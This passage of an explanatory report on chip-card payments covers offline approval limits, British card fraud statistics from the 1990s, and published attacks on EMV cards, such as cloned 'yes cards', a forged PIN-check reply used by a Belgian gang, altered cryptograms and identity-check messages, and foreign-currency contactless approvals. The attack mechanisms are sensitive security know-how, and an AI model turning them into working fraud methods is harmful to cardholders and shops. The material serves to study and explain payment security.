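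If the issuer finds a payment slightly odd but not odd enough to refuse, it can approve it and set the card's counters to their upper limits. That uses up the offline allowance, so the issuer should see the next payment too if the terminal has a connection. This helps when a card has been stolen but not reported, because resetting the counters would give the thief a new offline allowance after every approval. The issuer can also separately instruct the card to go online next time, and that instruction normally stays in force until a later verified reply removes it.

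The definitions also cover replies from a stand-in, such as a card network answering while the issuer's system is down. These replies are marked as coming from a stand-in, and the issuer can decide beforehand what the card should do with its counters when it receives one, whatever the stand-in's instructions. A cautious issuer could let the stand-in approve the payment but not restore the card's offline allowance.

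### Changing a card remotely

The issuer's reply can also carry commands for the chip, which the standard calls issuer scripts. The terminal passes each command to the card, even one the terminal does not recognise. The card can check a code attached to the command to confirm that it came from the issuer unaltered.

The standard includes commands to block or unblock a payment application, disable the whole card, and change or unblock the PIN. A blocked application declines every transaction until it is unblocked, while a disabled card permanently loses all its applications. Terminals must also deliver commands they do not recognise, so an issuer could send commands outside the standard, for example to lower a card's offline limits after a rise in fraud.

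The 2011 edition of EMVCo's volume on terminals limits the scripts in one reply to 128 bytes, enough for a few short commands. If the card reports an error, the terminal stops that script and sets a flag. It also reports the result to the acquirer, so the issuer can learn whether the change worked.

These commands can reach the card only in an online reply. If an issuer cancels a stolen card in its own records, the chip will still approve payments within its limits until it next goes online. The random draw and the offline count are therefore useful even when they send only a small payment to the issuer, because they give the issuer a chance to block the chip.

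The card also has to be at the terminal when the issuer's reply arrives. An inserted card will still be there, but a customer who taps will often have put the card away by then. The issuer can still decline the tapped payment, but it may not be able to change anything on the chip until someone next inserts the card.

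## Did fraud fall when more payments were sent to the bank?

British card fraud halved between 1991 and 1995, while shops were sending a growing share of payments to the issuer. Lower floor limits probably caused a large part of the fall, mostly by stopping thieves from using cards that the owner had already reported missing. Their effect is hard to separate from that of several other defences the banks brought in during the same years, and losses climbed again from 1996, to nearly £300 million in 2000. The cards had magnetic stripes and no chips, but the floor limit worked in much the same way as it does with chip cards, so the British experience is still a useful test of the rule.

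### Fraud just under the limit

Around 1990, dishonest shops could often be identified because the payments that later turned out to be fraudulent were all just below the shop's floor limit. According to Levi and colleagues, some staff sold information about the limit to fraudsters, and others agreed to accept cards they knew were stolen.

Cheque fraud followed the same pattern. British banks guaranteed a cheque up to a fixed amount, usually £50, if the customer showed a guarantee card. About 90% of cheque frauds in shops were for between £40 and £50. One bank, assuming that a thief used ten cheques, put its average loss per stolen cheque book at £370 with a £50 guarantee limit, £594 with a £100 limit and £777 with a £250 limit.

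A higher limit therefore went with a bigger loss, though a limit five times as high went with only about twice the loss. Customers with different limits may also have differed in other ways that affected these losses. Levi and colleagues also report how often fraudsters misused one bank's guarantee cards: one in 416 of the £50 cards, one in 273 of the £100 cards and one in 1,028 of the £250 cards. If this was the same bank, its average loss per card issued was about 89p, £2.18 and 76p respectively. The £250 cards cost the bank least per card, perhaps because it gave them to more careful customers.

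In the Barclaycard sample described earlier, thieves never used 43% of the 200 lost and stolen cards. On the others, they took an average of £513 in 11.5 transactions, or about £45 each time. These figures combine shop purchases with cash withdrawals at bank counters, which Levi and colleagues could not separate. Only 33 cards had more than ten fraudulent transactions, but they must have accounted for at least three quarters of all the fraudulent transactions in the sample. A magnetic stripe cannot count payments as a chip can, so nothing on the card would have stopped these long runs.

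An acquirer that suspected a shop could cut its floor limit to zero, though the competition for merchants described earlier made this harder. Levi and colleagues thought regulators should consider the importance of floor limits when deciding whether to allow anti-competitive practices. They also wanted banks to vary the limits remotely, so that neither thieves nor shop staff could predict which amounts would go unchecked. Some newer tills could already check every nth payment below the limit, or every payment between £40 and £50, which made a leaked limit much less useful.

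### Lower limits and lower losses

The banks responded mainly by lowering floor limits. According to *Preventing plastic card fraud in the UK* (Webb, 1996), they preferred this to measures that relied entirely on shop staff, such as photographs on cards, because cashiers who had to challenge a thief might face intimidation or violence.

There was also little reason to expect cashiers to catch much fraud themselves. In late 1990, the banks' trade body, the Association for Payment Clearing Services (APACS), ran a campaign against cheque fraud in over 100 shops in Manchester's Arndale Centre. Afterwards, 69% of cashiers called cheque fraud a very serious problem, up from 49%. One of the Home Office researchers then visited six stores in the scheme with a guarantee card whose signature was hard to read, and signed the cheques slowly in printed letters. Nobody called the helpline. Two cashiers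 commented on the faint signature, but the researcher was only advised to sign again on top of it. Levi and colleagues concluded that authorization calls caught more thieves because the cashier no longer had to decide whether to challenge the customer.

Calls were expensive, however. For every card that shops captured through authorization, issuers approved between 992 and 2,475 payments. At about £1 a call, each captured card cost roughly £1,000 to £2,500, while a thief who used a stolen Barclaycard took £513 on average. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of calls, since a call also prevents fraud when the thief runs out of the shop without the goods, even if the shop doesn't capture the card. But the cost helps explain why the banks started with the shops that had the most fraud, and why they gave retailers financial incentives to install electronic equipment.

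Levi and Handley, in *Prevention of Plastic Card Fraud*, a 1998 follow-up for the Home Office, reported that the share of card transactions needing the issuer's authorization rose from 10% in 1991 to 45% in 1996. Webb gives 10–12% before 1992 and 35% by 1995. Losses over the same period were as follows:

| Year | Share needing authorization | Total card fraud | Fraud as a share of card spending, excluding cash |
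|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10% | £165.6m | 0.38% |
| 1992 | – | £165.0m | 0.32% |
| 1993 | – | £129.8m | 0.22% |
| 1994 | – | £96.8m | 0.14% |
| 1995 | 35% | £83.3m | 0.10% |
| 1996 | 45% | £97.1m | 0.09% |

Levi and Handley put fraud at the point of sale at £124.1 million in 1991 and £60 million in 1996. Webb's figures, which stop at 1994, show total losses down by 41% and point-of-sale losses down by 49%. Most of the fall in point-of-sale fraud had therefore happened by 1994. The share of payments needing authorization kept rising for at least two more years, but losses fell little further. That would make sense if the first extra checks went to the shops with the most fraud and the later ones mostly covered honest customers, although fraudsters may also have been trying harder by then.

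The fall in the last column is steeper than the fall in losses because card spending more than doubled. Some of the fall in that column may also be due to a shift towards debit cards, which were spreading faster than credit cards and had half the fraud rate in 2000. That shift would have lowered the average rate somewhat even if neither kind of card had become safer, but it can't explain why losses in pounds also halved by 1995.

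Levi and Handley estimated that the measures of the 1990s had saved £748.6 million by the end of 1996, assuming that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 1991 level of 0.38% of spending. But the fraud rate was unusually high in 1991. Levi and colleagues had put the rate for many big credit card issuers at almost 0.25% in 1990, and the average at 0.13% in 1987. Those rates are not strictly comparable because they cover only credit cards, but a baseline of 0.25% would cut the estimated saving to about £310 million, and a baseline of 0.13% would eliminate it. Losses did fall, but nobody knows what would have happened without the measures.

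### How much credit do the lower limits deserve?

Britain lowered its floor limits everywhere within a few years, so there was no comparison group of shops that kept the old ones. In the same period, the banks introduced safer card delivery, a national hot card file, a shared blacklist of dishonest merchants, checks on card applications, and computer models of customers' spending. The order in which these measures arrived gives some idea of how each one affected fraud.

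Losses stopped growing in 1992, after rising by more than a third the year before. Macdonald (1993), in *Surge in plastic card fraud halted*, attributed this to the blacklist, the application checks and a Royal Mail database of areas where thieves intercepted new cards. The article does not mention floor limits.

Fraud losses first fell sharply in 1993, by £35.2 million. The Independent's *Banks cut losses by tackling card fraud* reported that the banks had aimed their authorization drive at the types of shop with the most fraud, including DIY stores, electrical retailers and jewellers. At those shops, fraud on cards that owners had reported lost or stolen fell by 75%. The national hot card file started only at the end of the year, so it cannot have done much to reduce that year's losses.

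This is the best evidence that lower limits worked, because it links the drop to the shops where the banks had made the change and to the kind of fraud that authorization should stop. It is not proof, because the banks had picked these shops for their high fraud, and an unusually high figure often falls without any intervention. Some thieves may also have moved to other shops, but they cannot have made up all their losses there, since the national total also fell.

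Safer delivery explains part of the fall in 1993. Fraud on cards stolen in the post cost £32.9 million in 1991, and The Independent reported a 39% drop since 1992. That would be a saving of about £12 million, or a third of the total fall that year. This saving overlaps with the effect of lower limits, because a thief who steals a card from the post still has to use it somewhere, often in a shop.

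Losses fell by another £33 million in 1994. The Independent's *Vigilance urged to halt card fraud* called increased authorization the main factor and attributed nearly £6 million of the fall to safer delivery. By then the hot card file was also running, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the lower limits because both stop the same frauds. Webb credits both measures without dividing the fall between them.

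The old hot card files worked poorly. One retail chain loaded new numbers only twice a week, and some thieves kept a card until they thought its number had dropped off the list. The new system sent the numbers to shops electronically and much faster. It could catch a reported card even on a payment below the floor limit, where authorization could catch it only if the shop happened to check that payment with the bank.

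Spending models could catch some thefts that nobody had reported. In 1990, Barclaycard tested a program called Fraudwatch, which looked for accounts that were being used suspiciously. It flagged 1,120 accounts, 59 of which contained fraud, and missed only eight other fraudulent accounts. About one alert in 19 was correct, compared with one in 12,000 for the previous system. Staff then telephoned the customers. Levi and colleagues thought the program would be much more valuable if it worked online, because the first few days after a theft matter most. Sending more payments to the bank for authorization therefore probably made the models more useful too, because the issuer saw payments sooner.

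Nearly all of these figures come from APACS, which represented the banks that ran the campaign. APACS supplied much of Webb's data and paid for Levi and Handley's study, although the Home Office vouched for that study's quality and independence. The banks had some reason to present their campaign as a success, but they also bore most of the losses and needed to know how large those losses were.

### Evidence from other countries

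In 1990, American shops requested authorization for a far larger share of card payments than British shops did. Visa's worldwide fraud losses that year were 0.11% of sales and MasterCard's were 0.10%, less than half the rate at many British issuers. These totals include the United States, so they fit the idea that authorization keeps fraud down, but they don't give the American rate separately.

Countries differed in so many ways that nobody could isolate the effect of authorization by comparing their fraud rates. German losses were 0.8% of turnover, more than three times the British rate, but Germany had only 3.4 million credit cards. MasterCard lost over eight times as much to fraud in Britain as in Italy, but Britain had about seven times as many cards. In Italy, organised criminals were also forcing merchants to process payments from stolen and counterfeit cards.

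France took a different approach: in early 1990 its banks decided to put chips on all their cards. About 4 million of the country's 18.7 million cards already had one. Criminals found that they could stamp on a stolen card to break the chip, and the shop would then key in the details by hand with few checks. The French programme was mainly a test of better cards, so even good figures on its results would not show how lowering floor limits alone affects fraud.

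### Before and after the owner reports the loss

The timing of fraud on stolen cards is the clearest sign of what authorization did. In *Criminal Justice and the Future of Payment Card Fraud*, Levi and Handley (2002) found that 70% of this fraud in 1991 took place after the owner had reported the card missing. The share fell to 40% by 1996 and 20% by 1999.

A falling share could simply mean that fraud before the report had grown, so it helps to convert the percentages into pounds. The losses of £124.1 million and £60 million that Levi and Handley place at the point of sale are probably losses on lost and stolen cards. Fraud Intelligence's *UK card fraud up by half* puts losses on such cards at £98.9 million in 2000, and Levi and Handley's later paper puts them at 80% of the 1991 level. That makes the 1991 level about £124 million. If the percentages also refer to the value of fraud, the losses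 divide roughly as follows:

| Year | Losses on lost and stolen cards | After the report | Before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | £124m | £87m | £37m |
| 1996 | £60m | £24m | £36m |
| 1999 | £80m | £16m | £64m |

On this estimate, the whole fall in fraud between 1991 and 1996 came from cards that owners had already reported, while fraud before the report hardly changed. This is what one would expect if authorization and the hot card file caused most of the fall, because both depend on the bank knowing about the theft. Safer cards or more careful owners should also have reduced fraud before the report.

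After 1996, fraud committed before the owner reported the card missing rose sharply. Levi and Handley's informants said that thieves knew they had only a short time before the bank blocked a card, and had started to spend faster. A thief who makes ten purchases on the first afternoon can finish before the owner calls the bank, and online authorization does little to stop that.

Total card spending roughly tripled between 1991 and 1999, so fraud committed before a card was reported missing (the last column) fell by almost half per pound spent. Spending models may have contributed, because they can stop a card before its owner notices it is gone. Levi and Handley considered the models very successful but gave no separate figure for the fraud they prevented.

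### The rebound

Total losses rose from £83.3 million in 1995 to £97.1 million in 1996, and Hansard (2002) gives £122.0 million for 1997 and £135.0 million for 1998. After a rise of about 40% in 1999, they went up another 55% in 2000 to £292.6 million, far above the 1991 level. But the kind of fraud had changed:

| Type of fraud | 1991 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | about £124m | £98.9m |
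| Cards stolen in the post | £32.9m | £17.3m |
| Counterfeit cards | under £5m | £102.5m |
| Remote purchases | about £0.4m | £56.8m |
| Applications and other | about £4m | £17.1m |

Fraud Intelligence gives the main amounts for 2000, and most of the 1991 amounts are calculated from Levi and Handley's comparisons between the two years. Fraud involving counterfeit cards and remote purchases cost £159.3 million in 2000, or 54% of all losses, compared with about 3% in 1991. Without it, losses would have been lower in 2000 than in 1991, even though customers spent about four times as much on their cards.

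Floor limits did little against either kind. Criminals most often made counterfeit cards by skimming, which meant copying the data from a customer's magnetic stripe, often in a restaurant or petrol station, and writing it onto another card. The owner still had the original, so had nothing to report. Unlike a chip's cryptogram, the data on a stripe stays the same for every payment, so the issuer could not tell a good copy from the real card. Even if every payment on the copy went to the issuer for authorization, the issuer could still approve them all unless the spending looked unusual.

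A buyer paying by telephone, mail order or internet needed only the card details. The shop had no card to inspect, and again the owner often didn't know anything was wrong. Despite the publicity about online crime, Finextra's *UK counterfeit card fraud losses double* put internet fraud at only £7 million in 2000. Banks responded by checking the buyer's address and a security code from the card, which gave the issuer better evidence for judging a payment.

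Losses on lost and stolen cards, an older kind of fraud, also grew, from about £60 million in 1996 to £98.9 million in 2000, which was roughly a fifth of the total increase. The banks had not gone back to high floor limits in the meantime. Levi and Handley describe a tendency in 2002 to authorize as many payments as possible in sectors with a lot of fraud. The extra losses on stolen cards probably came from thieves spending faster before the cards were reported missing, along with the growth in card use.

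Levi and Handley doubted that lower limits had pushed thieves into counterfeiting, because forging cards takes different skills, equipment and contacts from using stolen ones. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Losses fell for three years with no comparable rise elsewhere, and when The Independent reported on fraud after the low point of 1995, counterfeits still made up only about 10% of it. Counterfeiting surged later, when forgery became cheap. Investigators told Levi and Handley that the price of a good counterfeit card had dropped from about £700 to £50 in three years, and that skimmed card numbers sold for £5 to £25 each.

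Cheap copying seems to have opened up a new kind of fraud, which authorization could not stop because the issuer lacked the information to recognise it. If thieves had merely switched from stolen cards to copied ones, total losses should not have halved first. Some criminals may also have switched, because banks could now quickly block a stolen card, while the owner of a copied card would not notice it missing. A gang that already knew how to sell stolen goods could use the same buyers.

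Banks then introduced cards with chips and PINs. Levi (2008), in *Combating Identity and Other Forms of Payment Fraud in the UK*, reports that losses at British retailers fell by £146.7 million between 2004 and 2006, after this change, even though card spending was still growing. But the new cards kept their magnetic stripes, which criminals went on copying for use in countries that had not yet switched to chip cards.

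## How have attackers got payments approved without the bank?

Most known attacks on chip cards exploit something that a terminal, a card or an issuer accepted without checking. Criminals have made money from at least three of these gaps: signatures that a forger could copy, an unprotected reply about the PIN, and issuers that did not check cryptograms. Researchers have found many others, but some have worked only on the researchers' own equipment or in a mathematical model.

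### Signatures that a forger could copy

Banks introduced chips partly to stop the card copying that had raised British losses in the late 1990s. But British banks at first chose the cheapest form of offline data authentication, a static signature. The bank signs the card's fixed data, including the card number and expiry date, once, and the chip gives the same signature to every terminal. The terminal can confirm that a real bank signed the data, but not that the chip is the one the bank issued.

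A forger could therefore copy the signed data onto a blank chip and pass the terminal's check. The copy's cryptogram would be wrong, but in an offline payment the fraudster would have left with the goods before anyone noticed, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. The forger also didn't need the victim's PIN, because they could program the chip to accept any number. The industry calls such a copy a "yes card".

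The settings that EMVCo recommends against the all-zero card don't stop a yes card, because its signature is valid.

Consult Hyperion, a payments consultancy, demonstrated the problem with its own blank white cards. It could load any text in place of a cryptogram, such as "SDA ANTICS" (SDA stands for static data authentication), and the cards still worked in terminals.

Criminals used yes cards too, at least in France, which had put chips on its cards years before Britain did. Stervinou (2015), in *Monitoring Payment Fraud*, recalls that a breach of French chip security in the late 1990s drew so much media attention that the legislature included measures against it in the Everyday Security Act of 2001. Around the end of 2008, the Interior Ministry told the deputy Marc Dolez, in reply to a written question, that yes-card fraud had almost disappeared, and credited this partly to the police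 and their partners. It described the cards as blank chips that a criminal had programmed with calculated data or with data from a lost or expired card. It is unclear how much money the criminals made.

In Britain, a fair number of payments were made offline, where a yes card could go undetected. A 2006 trade report, *UK Banks Expected To Move To DDA EMV Cards*, put the country's card payments at 6.2 billion a year, with one in five offline. In about 1.2 billion payments a year, then, no issuer checked the cryptogram before the customer left. Randomly selecting payments to send online gave some protection, since a yes card fails at its first contact with the issuer.

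The lasting remedy was a dynamic signature. The chip has its own private key and signs a new random number from the terminal at each payment, so an old signature cannot be reused. Most of Europe had used dynamic signatures since it introduced chip and PIN, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, and British banks began to switch once the price difference became marginal. The Smart Payment Association (2009), an industry body, reported in a 2015 update to its paper that the vast majority of new payment cards had dynamic signatures.

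### Cryptograms that the bank rejects later

A dynamic signature shows that the chip is genuine, but some versions do not cover the cryptogram. With those versions, the terminal can verify the card's signature and still store a cryptogram that an attacker has altered on its way from the card.

Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020), in *The EMV Standard*, found this weakness with a mathematical model of the standard. They ran it in Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker who controls the messages between card and terminal could break a security rule. One of their rules was that the bank should never decline a payment the terminal has accepted. Hofmeier and colleagues call this rule "no delayed decline" and list it among six properties a card payment system should have.

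The model covered 40 configurations of the standard. The rule applied to 32 of them and failed in 17. In all 17, the card used a static signature or a dynamic one that left out the cryptogram. The rule never failed with the fuller signature that most Mastercard payments use. Among contactless payments, it failed only for small ones, because large ones went to the issuer in the model.

To exploit the weakness, a customer would make a small offline payment with a genuine card while a device between the card and the terminal altered the cryptogram. The terminal would accept the payment, but when the shop later claimed its money, the issuer would find the wrong cryptogram and should refuse to pay. Hofmeier and colleagues call this the "merchant-holding-the-bag" attack.

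Basin and colleagues did not try this attack in a shop, because a successful test would have defrauded the shopkeeper. They also doubted that criminals would want to use it, since the sums are small and the customer's bank would eventually act on complaints from shops. A thief with a stolen card has even less reason to use it, because that card's real cryptogram works just as well at an offline terminal. The attack is useful mainly to people who want to avoid paying for their own shopping, and their bank knows who they are. Their card's chip also keeps counting its offline payments, which limits how often they could use the attack.

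By 2020, attackers already had few chances to get a payment approved offline. Basin and colleagues made more than 30 test payments and none went offline, which fits with the zero floor limit Visa had introduced the year before.

They proposed either having terminals send every payment to the issuer or having the signature cover the cryptogram. They preferred the first remedy, online authorization, because it needs no change to the standard or to cards already in use, but accepted that public transport and parking meters might need the second.

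In the altered-cryptogram attack, the terminal shows an ordinary approval, so the shop has no reason to expect a later decline. Deferred authorization also exposes a shop to a delayed decline, but the shop knows the risk when it accepts the payment.

### Limits that applied only in pounds

In 2014, researchers at Newcastle University found that some British credit cards would approve a contactless payment of almost a million euros without a PIN or any contact with the bank. At the time, contactless payments in Britain were limited to £20 each, and a customer had to use a PIN after five contactless payments in a row, so a thief should have been able to take at most £100.

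Emms, Arief and colleagues, in *Harvesting High Value Foreign Currency Transactions from EMV Contactless Credit Cards*, came across the problem while they were writing a formal description of the standard. They could not find a rule for what should happen when the card and the terminal use different currencies, so they tested some real cards. The results depended on the type of card:

| Card | Contactless payments in pounds | Contactless payments in euros or dollars |
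|---|---|---|
| Visa credit | Approved offline up to a total of £85 | Approved offline up to 999,999.99 |
| Visa debit | Approved offline up to a total of £45 | Refused |
| Mastercard | Card requested online authorization | Card requested online authorization |

The researchers used a phone as the payment terminal. In one test, it got an approval from a card inside a leather wallet in a volunteer's jeans pocket. Over 20 such payments, the exchange took 478 milliseconds on average.

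The floor limit and the one-way rule offer no protection here because the attacker controls the terminal. Only the card's own limits remain. These stopped payments in pounds at £85 or £45, but the Visa credit cards did not apply them to other currencies.

To turn the approvals into money, a criminal would need to submit them through a merchant account. The cryptogram doesn't cover the merchant's details, so the criminal could add these later. The cryptogram would be valid because a genuine card had computed it for that amount and currency, so the issuer could not detect the fraud from it alone. Emms and colleagues thought a criminal would choose amounts of €100 to €200, which most victims could afford and might not notice straight away.

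The researchers wrote software for the merchant's side but never tested it with a real acquirer, so they showed that the cards would approve the payments but not that anyone could collect the money. Hofmeier and colleagues therefore consider it unclear whether the attack is practical. They also note that a dishonest merchant is not anonymous, because the acquirer knows who holds the account.

Emms and colleagues suggested that cards should require either online authorization or chip and PIN for contactless payments in foreign currencies. When Basin and colleagues later tried to repeat the experiment, every modern card they tested asked for a PIN for large payments in any currency. Newer cards no longer seem to have the flaw, though not necessarily because of the paper by Emms and colleagues.

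### A false answer about the PIN

The best-documented criminal case began with an academic demonstration. When a customer types in a PIN, the terminal may send it to the chip, which replies whether it is correct. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that nothing protected this reply from tampering. A device placed between a stolen card and the terminal could tell the terminal that any PIN was correct. The chip never received a PIN, so it continued as if the shop had asked for a signature.

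Everything else about the card was genuine, including its signature and cryptogram, so the trick could also work online as long as the issuer did not know about the theft.

The researchers told the banks in early December 2009 and published two months later. They used a laptop, a card reader, a circuit board and a hand-made imitation card. According to *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015), the British banks' trade body responded that the method "will never present a real threat to our customers' cards". EMVCo thought suitable countermeasures already existed.

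In May 2011, the French banks' card organisation noticed that somebody in Belgium was using a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues examined one of the forgeries for the criminal investigation and described it in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (2015). The gang had fitted the interfering device inside the card. Each forgery held two chips, one from a stolen card and one that communicated with the terminal and gave the false answer about the PIN. The plastic body came from a different stolen card.

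In a presentation of the case under the same title, Ferradi counts 40 modified cards and 7,000 transactions, with a net loss of just under €600,000. On average, that is about 175 payments per card and no more than €86 per payment.

An average of 175 payments per card is surprisingly high, given that the chip counts offline payments and the issuer can refuse a stolen card. Either the cards had high offline limits, issuers approved many of the payments, or the gang had also found a way round those checks.

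The forgery was 0.4 to 0.7 mm thicker than a normal card, and the card number printed on it did not match the one in the chip. An attentive cashier might have noticed either problem, although the British experiments with signatures suggest that few would have looked. The forensic work took three months and included X-rays and measurements of the card's power consumption, which showed that the second chip did not pass the PIN to the stolen one.

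According to SecurityWeek, investigators found the gang by comparing the times and places of the payments with records of the SIM cards that had been nearby. The comparison led them to a 25-year-old woman and later to other members, including the engineer who had made the cards. Finextra's *Researchers reveal chip and PIN hack* reports five arrests in 2011 and 2012.

According to G5 Cyber Security's *Researchers publish chip-and-PIN fraud report, $680,000 stolen by clever crooks*, checks in the card networks and new terminal software ended the fraud. Basin and colleagues' model indicates that the original attack still works on old cards that support neither dynamic signatures nor PIN checks by the issuer. When the issuer checks the PIN, the card sends no reply about the PIN that an attacker could forge.

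### Payments that reached a bank that did not check

Escalation protects against fraud only if the issuer verifies what it receives. In 2014, criminals took money from banks in North America using payments that were sent online for approval, although checking the cryptograms should have exposed the fraud.

KrebsOnSecurity (2014) reported that at least three American banks had received tens of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges from Brazil. The card numbers came mainly from a data theft at the retailer Home Depot. The charges arrived as chip payments, although the banks had not yet issued any chip cards. According to one of the banks, Mastercard thought the thieves most likely controlled a payment terminal and were inserting stolen card numbers into a recording of a real chip payment.

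That bank, a small one in New England, received about $120,000 of these charges in less than two days. It blocked $80,000, but the other $40,000 got through because a processor was approving payments for the bank while the bank's main systems were offline. A processor standing in for a bank can therefore approve fraud that the bank would have recognised.

The bank was also lucky to have no chip cards, because it could tell that a chip payment on one of its accounts was suspicious. Avivah Litan, a fraud analyst at the research firm Gartner, told KrebsOnSecurity that a bank with some chip cards might have fared worse.

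Canadian banks had seen the same fraud several months earlier, and one suffered what Litan called a fairly large loss. That bank had set up its system incorrectly and checked neither the cryptogram nor the card's payment counter, so it approved chip payments with any cryptogram or none. Litan thought the thieves knew this, and also knew that banks tend to relax their other fraud checks for chip payments. If so, labelling the payments as chip payments made the fraud easier than it would have been with ordinary magnetic-stripe payments, because the bank trusted the label without verifying it.

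KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later described a black-market service that helped thieves commit this kind of fraud, so people who could not have discovered the weakness themselves could still exploit it.

#### Repeated payments

An issuer that checks the cryptogram can still accept a replayed payment if it ignores the counter. A counter value that the issuer has already seen, or one lower than the last, suggests a replay. Galloway (2019), in *First Contact*, tested cards from Britain, the rest of Europe, the United States and Asia, and found issuers that accepted replayed contactless payments. The longest delay was 11 days and the highest number of replays was 12.

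This replay was a demonstration by researchers, and Hofmeier and colleagues note that it needs a modified terminal. They also observe that the EMV specification does not include the issuer's check that the counter values are in order. Each issuer decides whether to use this evidence from the chip.

#### Data that the cryptogram does not cover

A correct cryptogram confirms only the data that went into it. Basin and colleagues found that, in the usual form of online Visa contactless payment, neither a signature nor the cryptogram covered the card's message about how the customer had proved their identity. A phone can check its owner's fingerprint, so the terminal does not ask for a PIN if it receives a message that the phone has done this. The researchers altered the message from a plastic card so that it appeared to come from such a phone.

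They did this with their own cards at real terminals and paid for everything they bought. One purchase, in a staffed shop, came to about $190, over the limit for paying without a PIN. Unlike the altered cryptogram, this attack worked in practice, and on payments the issuer approved online.

Issuers could have spotted the contradiction. Hofmeier and colleagues explain that other data in the payment show whether it came from a plastic card or a phone, and a plastic card cannot perform a phone's fingerprint check. The issuers evidently did not look for this mismatch. Basin and colleagues recommended that terminals also verify a dynamic signature for online Visa payments, because that signature does cover the message.

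Mastercard's signature gives more protection, but researchers got terminals to skip it. In 2023 work that Hofmeier and colleagues summarise, Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo replaced the card's reference to a root authority with an invalid one. The terminal could not find a matching key, so it flagged a failed signature check and did not request a signature from the card. On many terminals, the acquirer's denial code had a 0 for this flag, so the payment continued. The researchers could then alter the card's list of acceptable identity checks, which the cryptogram does not cover, to avoid the PIN.

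EMVCo's recommended settings send such a payment to the issuer, but here the card was genuine and the cryptogram correct, so the issuer's check could not reveal the change. If the local check and the issuer's check protect different data, a failed local check can be a reason to refuse a payment even when the issuer's check succeeds.

### Why the flaws persist

Refusing every payment with a failed signature check would have stopped the 2023 attack, but it would also have stopped some genuine payments. Hofmeier and colleagues give this trade-off as one reason why the flaws have lasted so long. If one genuine payment in 1,000 fails the check because of a missing key or some other fault, and one payment in 100,000 is an attack of this kind, a terminal that refused every payment that failed would turn away about 100 honest customers for each fraud it stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends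 on the size of the frauds and on how many of those customers would pay another way.

The parties also want different things, and each card network has had its own version of the contactless protocol. A setting that suits one network or bank can create a security gap when its cards are used at another's terminals.

Backward compatibility is another reason, because contactless payments grew out of the older contact standard and kept some of its functions. For example, Newcastle researchers found that Visa cards would check a PIN over the contactless link, although this check was intended only for inserted cards. An attacker with a hidden reader could test PIN guesses on a card in somebody's wallet.

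Most cards also still have a magnetic stripe. Researchers have shown that data read from a contactless card can be enough to make a working stripe copy, because some issuers do not properly check the security code that should distinguish contactless data from stripe data. Mastercard has announced that it will remove the stripe from future cards, but Hofmeier and colleagues found that cards still had it in 2025.

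The standard has also become hard to check in full. Emms and colleagues counted 765 pages in four books for contact payments, and 2,392 pages in fourteen books with contactless included. By 2025, the contactless specification alone ran to more than 2,500 pages in fifteen books, according to Hofmeier and colleagues. Much of the important behaviour is optional or, like the issuer's checks, outside the public specification.

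Banks and networks usually respond to an attack with the smallest change that stops it. In 2021, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo tricked terminals into treating a Mastercard as a Visa card, which let them use the Visa attack to avoid the PIN. Mastercard responded by checking in its network that the card number matched the brand the terminal had recorded, and tests showed that this worked. But the message that identifies the card's brand remained unprotected, and researchers altered it again in 2023 to extend their newer attack to Maestro cards.

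Hofmeier and colleagues want designers to prove the security of such protocols mathematically and to test real cards and terminals. The 2020 model shows why both are necessary. Researchers used it to find the altered-cryptogram attack without having to defraud a shop, but they missed the confusion between Visa and Mastercard because the model did not allow for a payment that begins under Visa's rules and ends in Mastercard's network. They later extended the model to include such payments and used it to verify their proposed fixes.

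## How much may be approved offline today, and who pays for mistakes?

The amount that a card and terminal may approve without contacting the issuer ranges from nothing in the United States to 20,000 kroner, about €2,700, on Denmark's national debit card, the Dankort. Visa moved to a zero floor limit in 2019, but since 2025 card networks and central banks in Europe have been extending offline approval again so that shops can take cards as usual when the line is down. The issuer usually pays for a mistaken offline approval, but the shop usually pays if it hands over the goods before asking the issuer.

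### No offline approvals in the United States

Basin and colleagues wanted terminals to send every payment to the issuer, and American terminals already do. Visa has also dropped much of the technology for offline decisions there. Its 2020 guide for American acquirers advises against offline data authentication, since the issuer sees every payment anyway, and says that PIN checks by the chip do not apply in the American market. The guide makes an exception for places such as public transport, where a reader may have to check that a card is genuine before the issuer answers.

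This leaves banks with fewer settings to get wrong, but an American shop can't simply raise its floor limit when it loses its connection. Its terminal may be unable to check a card's digital signature, and the customer's card may be unable to check a PIN. The shop can defer the authorization, ask for cash or stop selling. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports that a ransomware attack on the processor BridgePay in February led some American merchants and local governments to accept only cash.

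### When is it worth asking the bank?

Sending a payment to the issuer makes sense if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of asking. That cost includes the message itself, the delay at the till, and the honest sales the shop loses when the issuer wrongly refuses a payment. For a payment of amount a, the shop and the bank together come out ahead by asking if

p × k × a > c + w × m × a

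Here p is the chance that the issuer would rightly refuse the payment, k is the cost of the goods as a share of their price, c is the cost of the message and the delay, w is the chance that a wrong refusal loses an honest sale, and m is the shop's profit margin.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, the goods cost the shop 75% of their price, and the message and delay cost 1p. The issuer wrongly refuses one honest customer in 500, and half of those customers leave without buying anything, so w is also one in 1,000. On a £40 basket, asking the issuer prevents an expected loss of 3p. Asking costs 1p for the message and delay and another 1p in lost profit, so it is only just worth it.

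With these invented numbers, the two sides are equal at £20, which would be the best floor limit. The result depends heavily on the cost of asking:

| Cost of message and delay | Best floor limit |
|---|---|
| £1 | £2,000 |
| 1p | £20 |
| 0.1p | £2 |

The first row uses the 1990 price of an authorization call. Cheap data links are therefore enough to bring the best limit close to zero, even if fraud is no more common than before.

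The formula still overstates the best limit, because it treats p as fixed. Thieves who know the limit keep their payments just below it, as they did in Britain around 1990, so bad payments become more common in the range that the terminal approves alone. Refusing one payment may also prevent later ones on the same stolen card, which is another reason for a lower limit. British limits in 1990 must have been far below £2,000, given the share of payments that shops sent for authorization.

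#### The same shop without a connection

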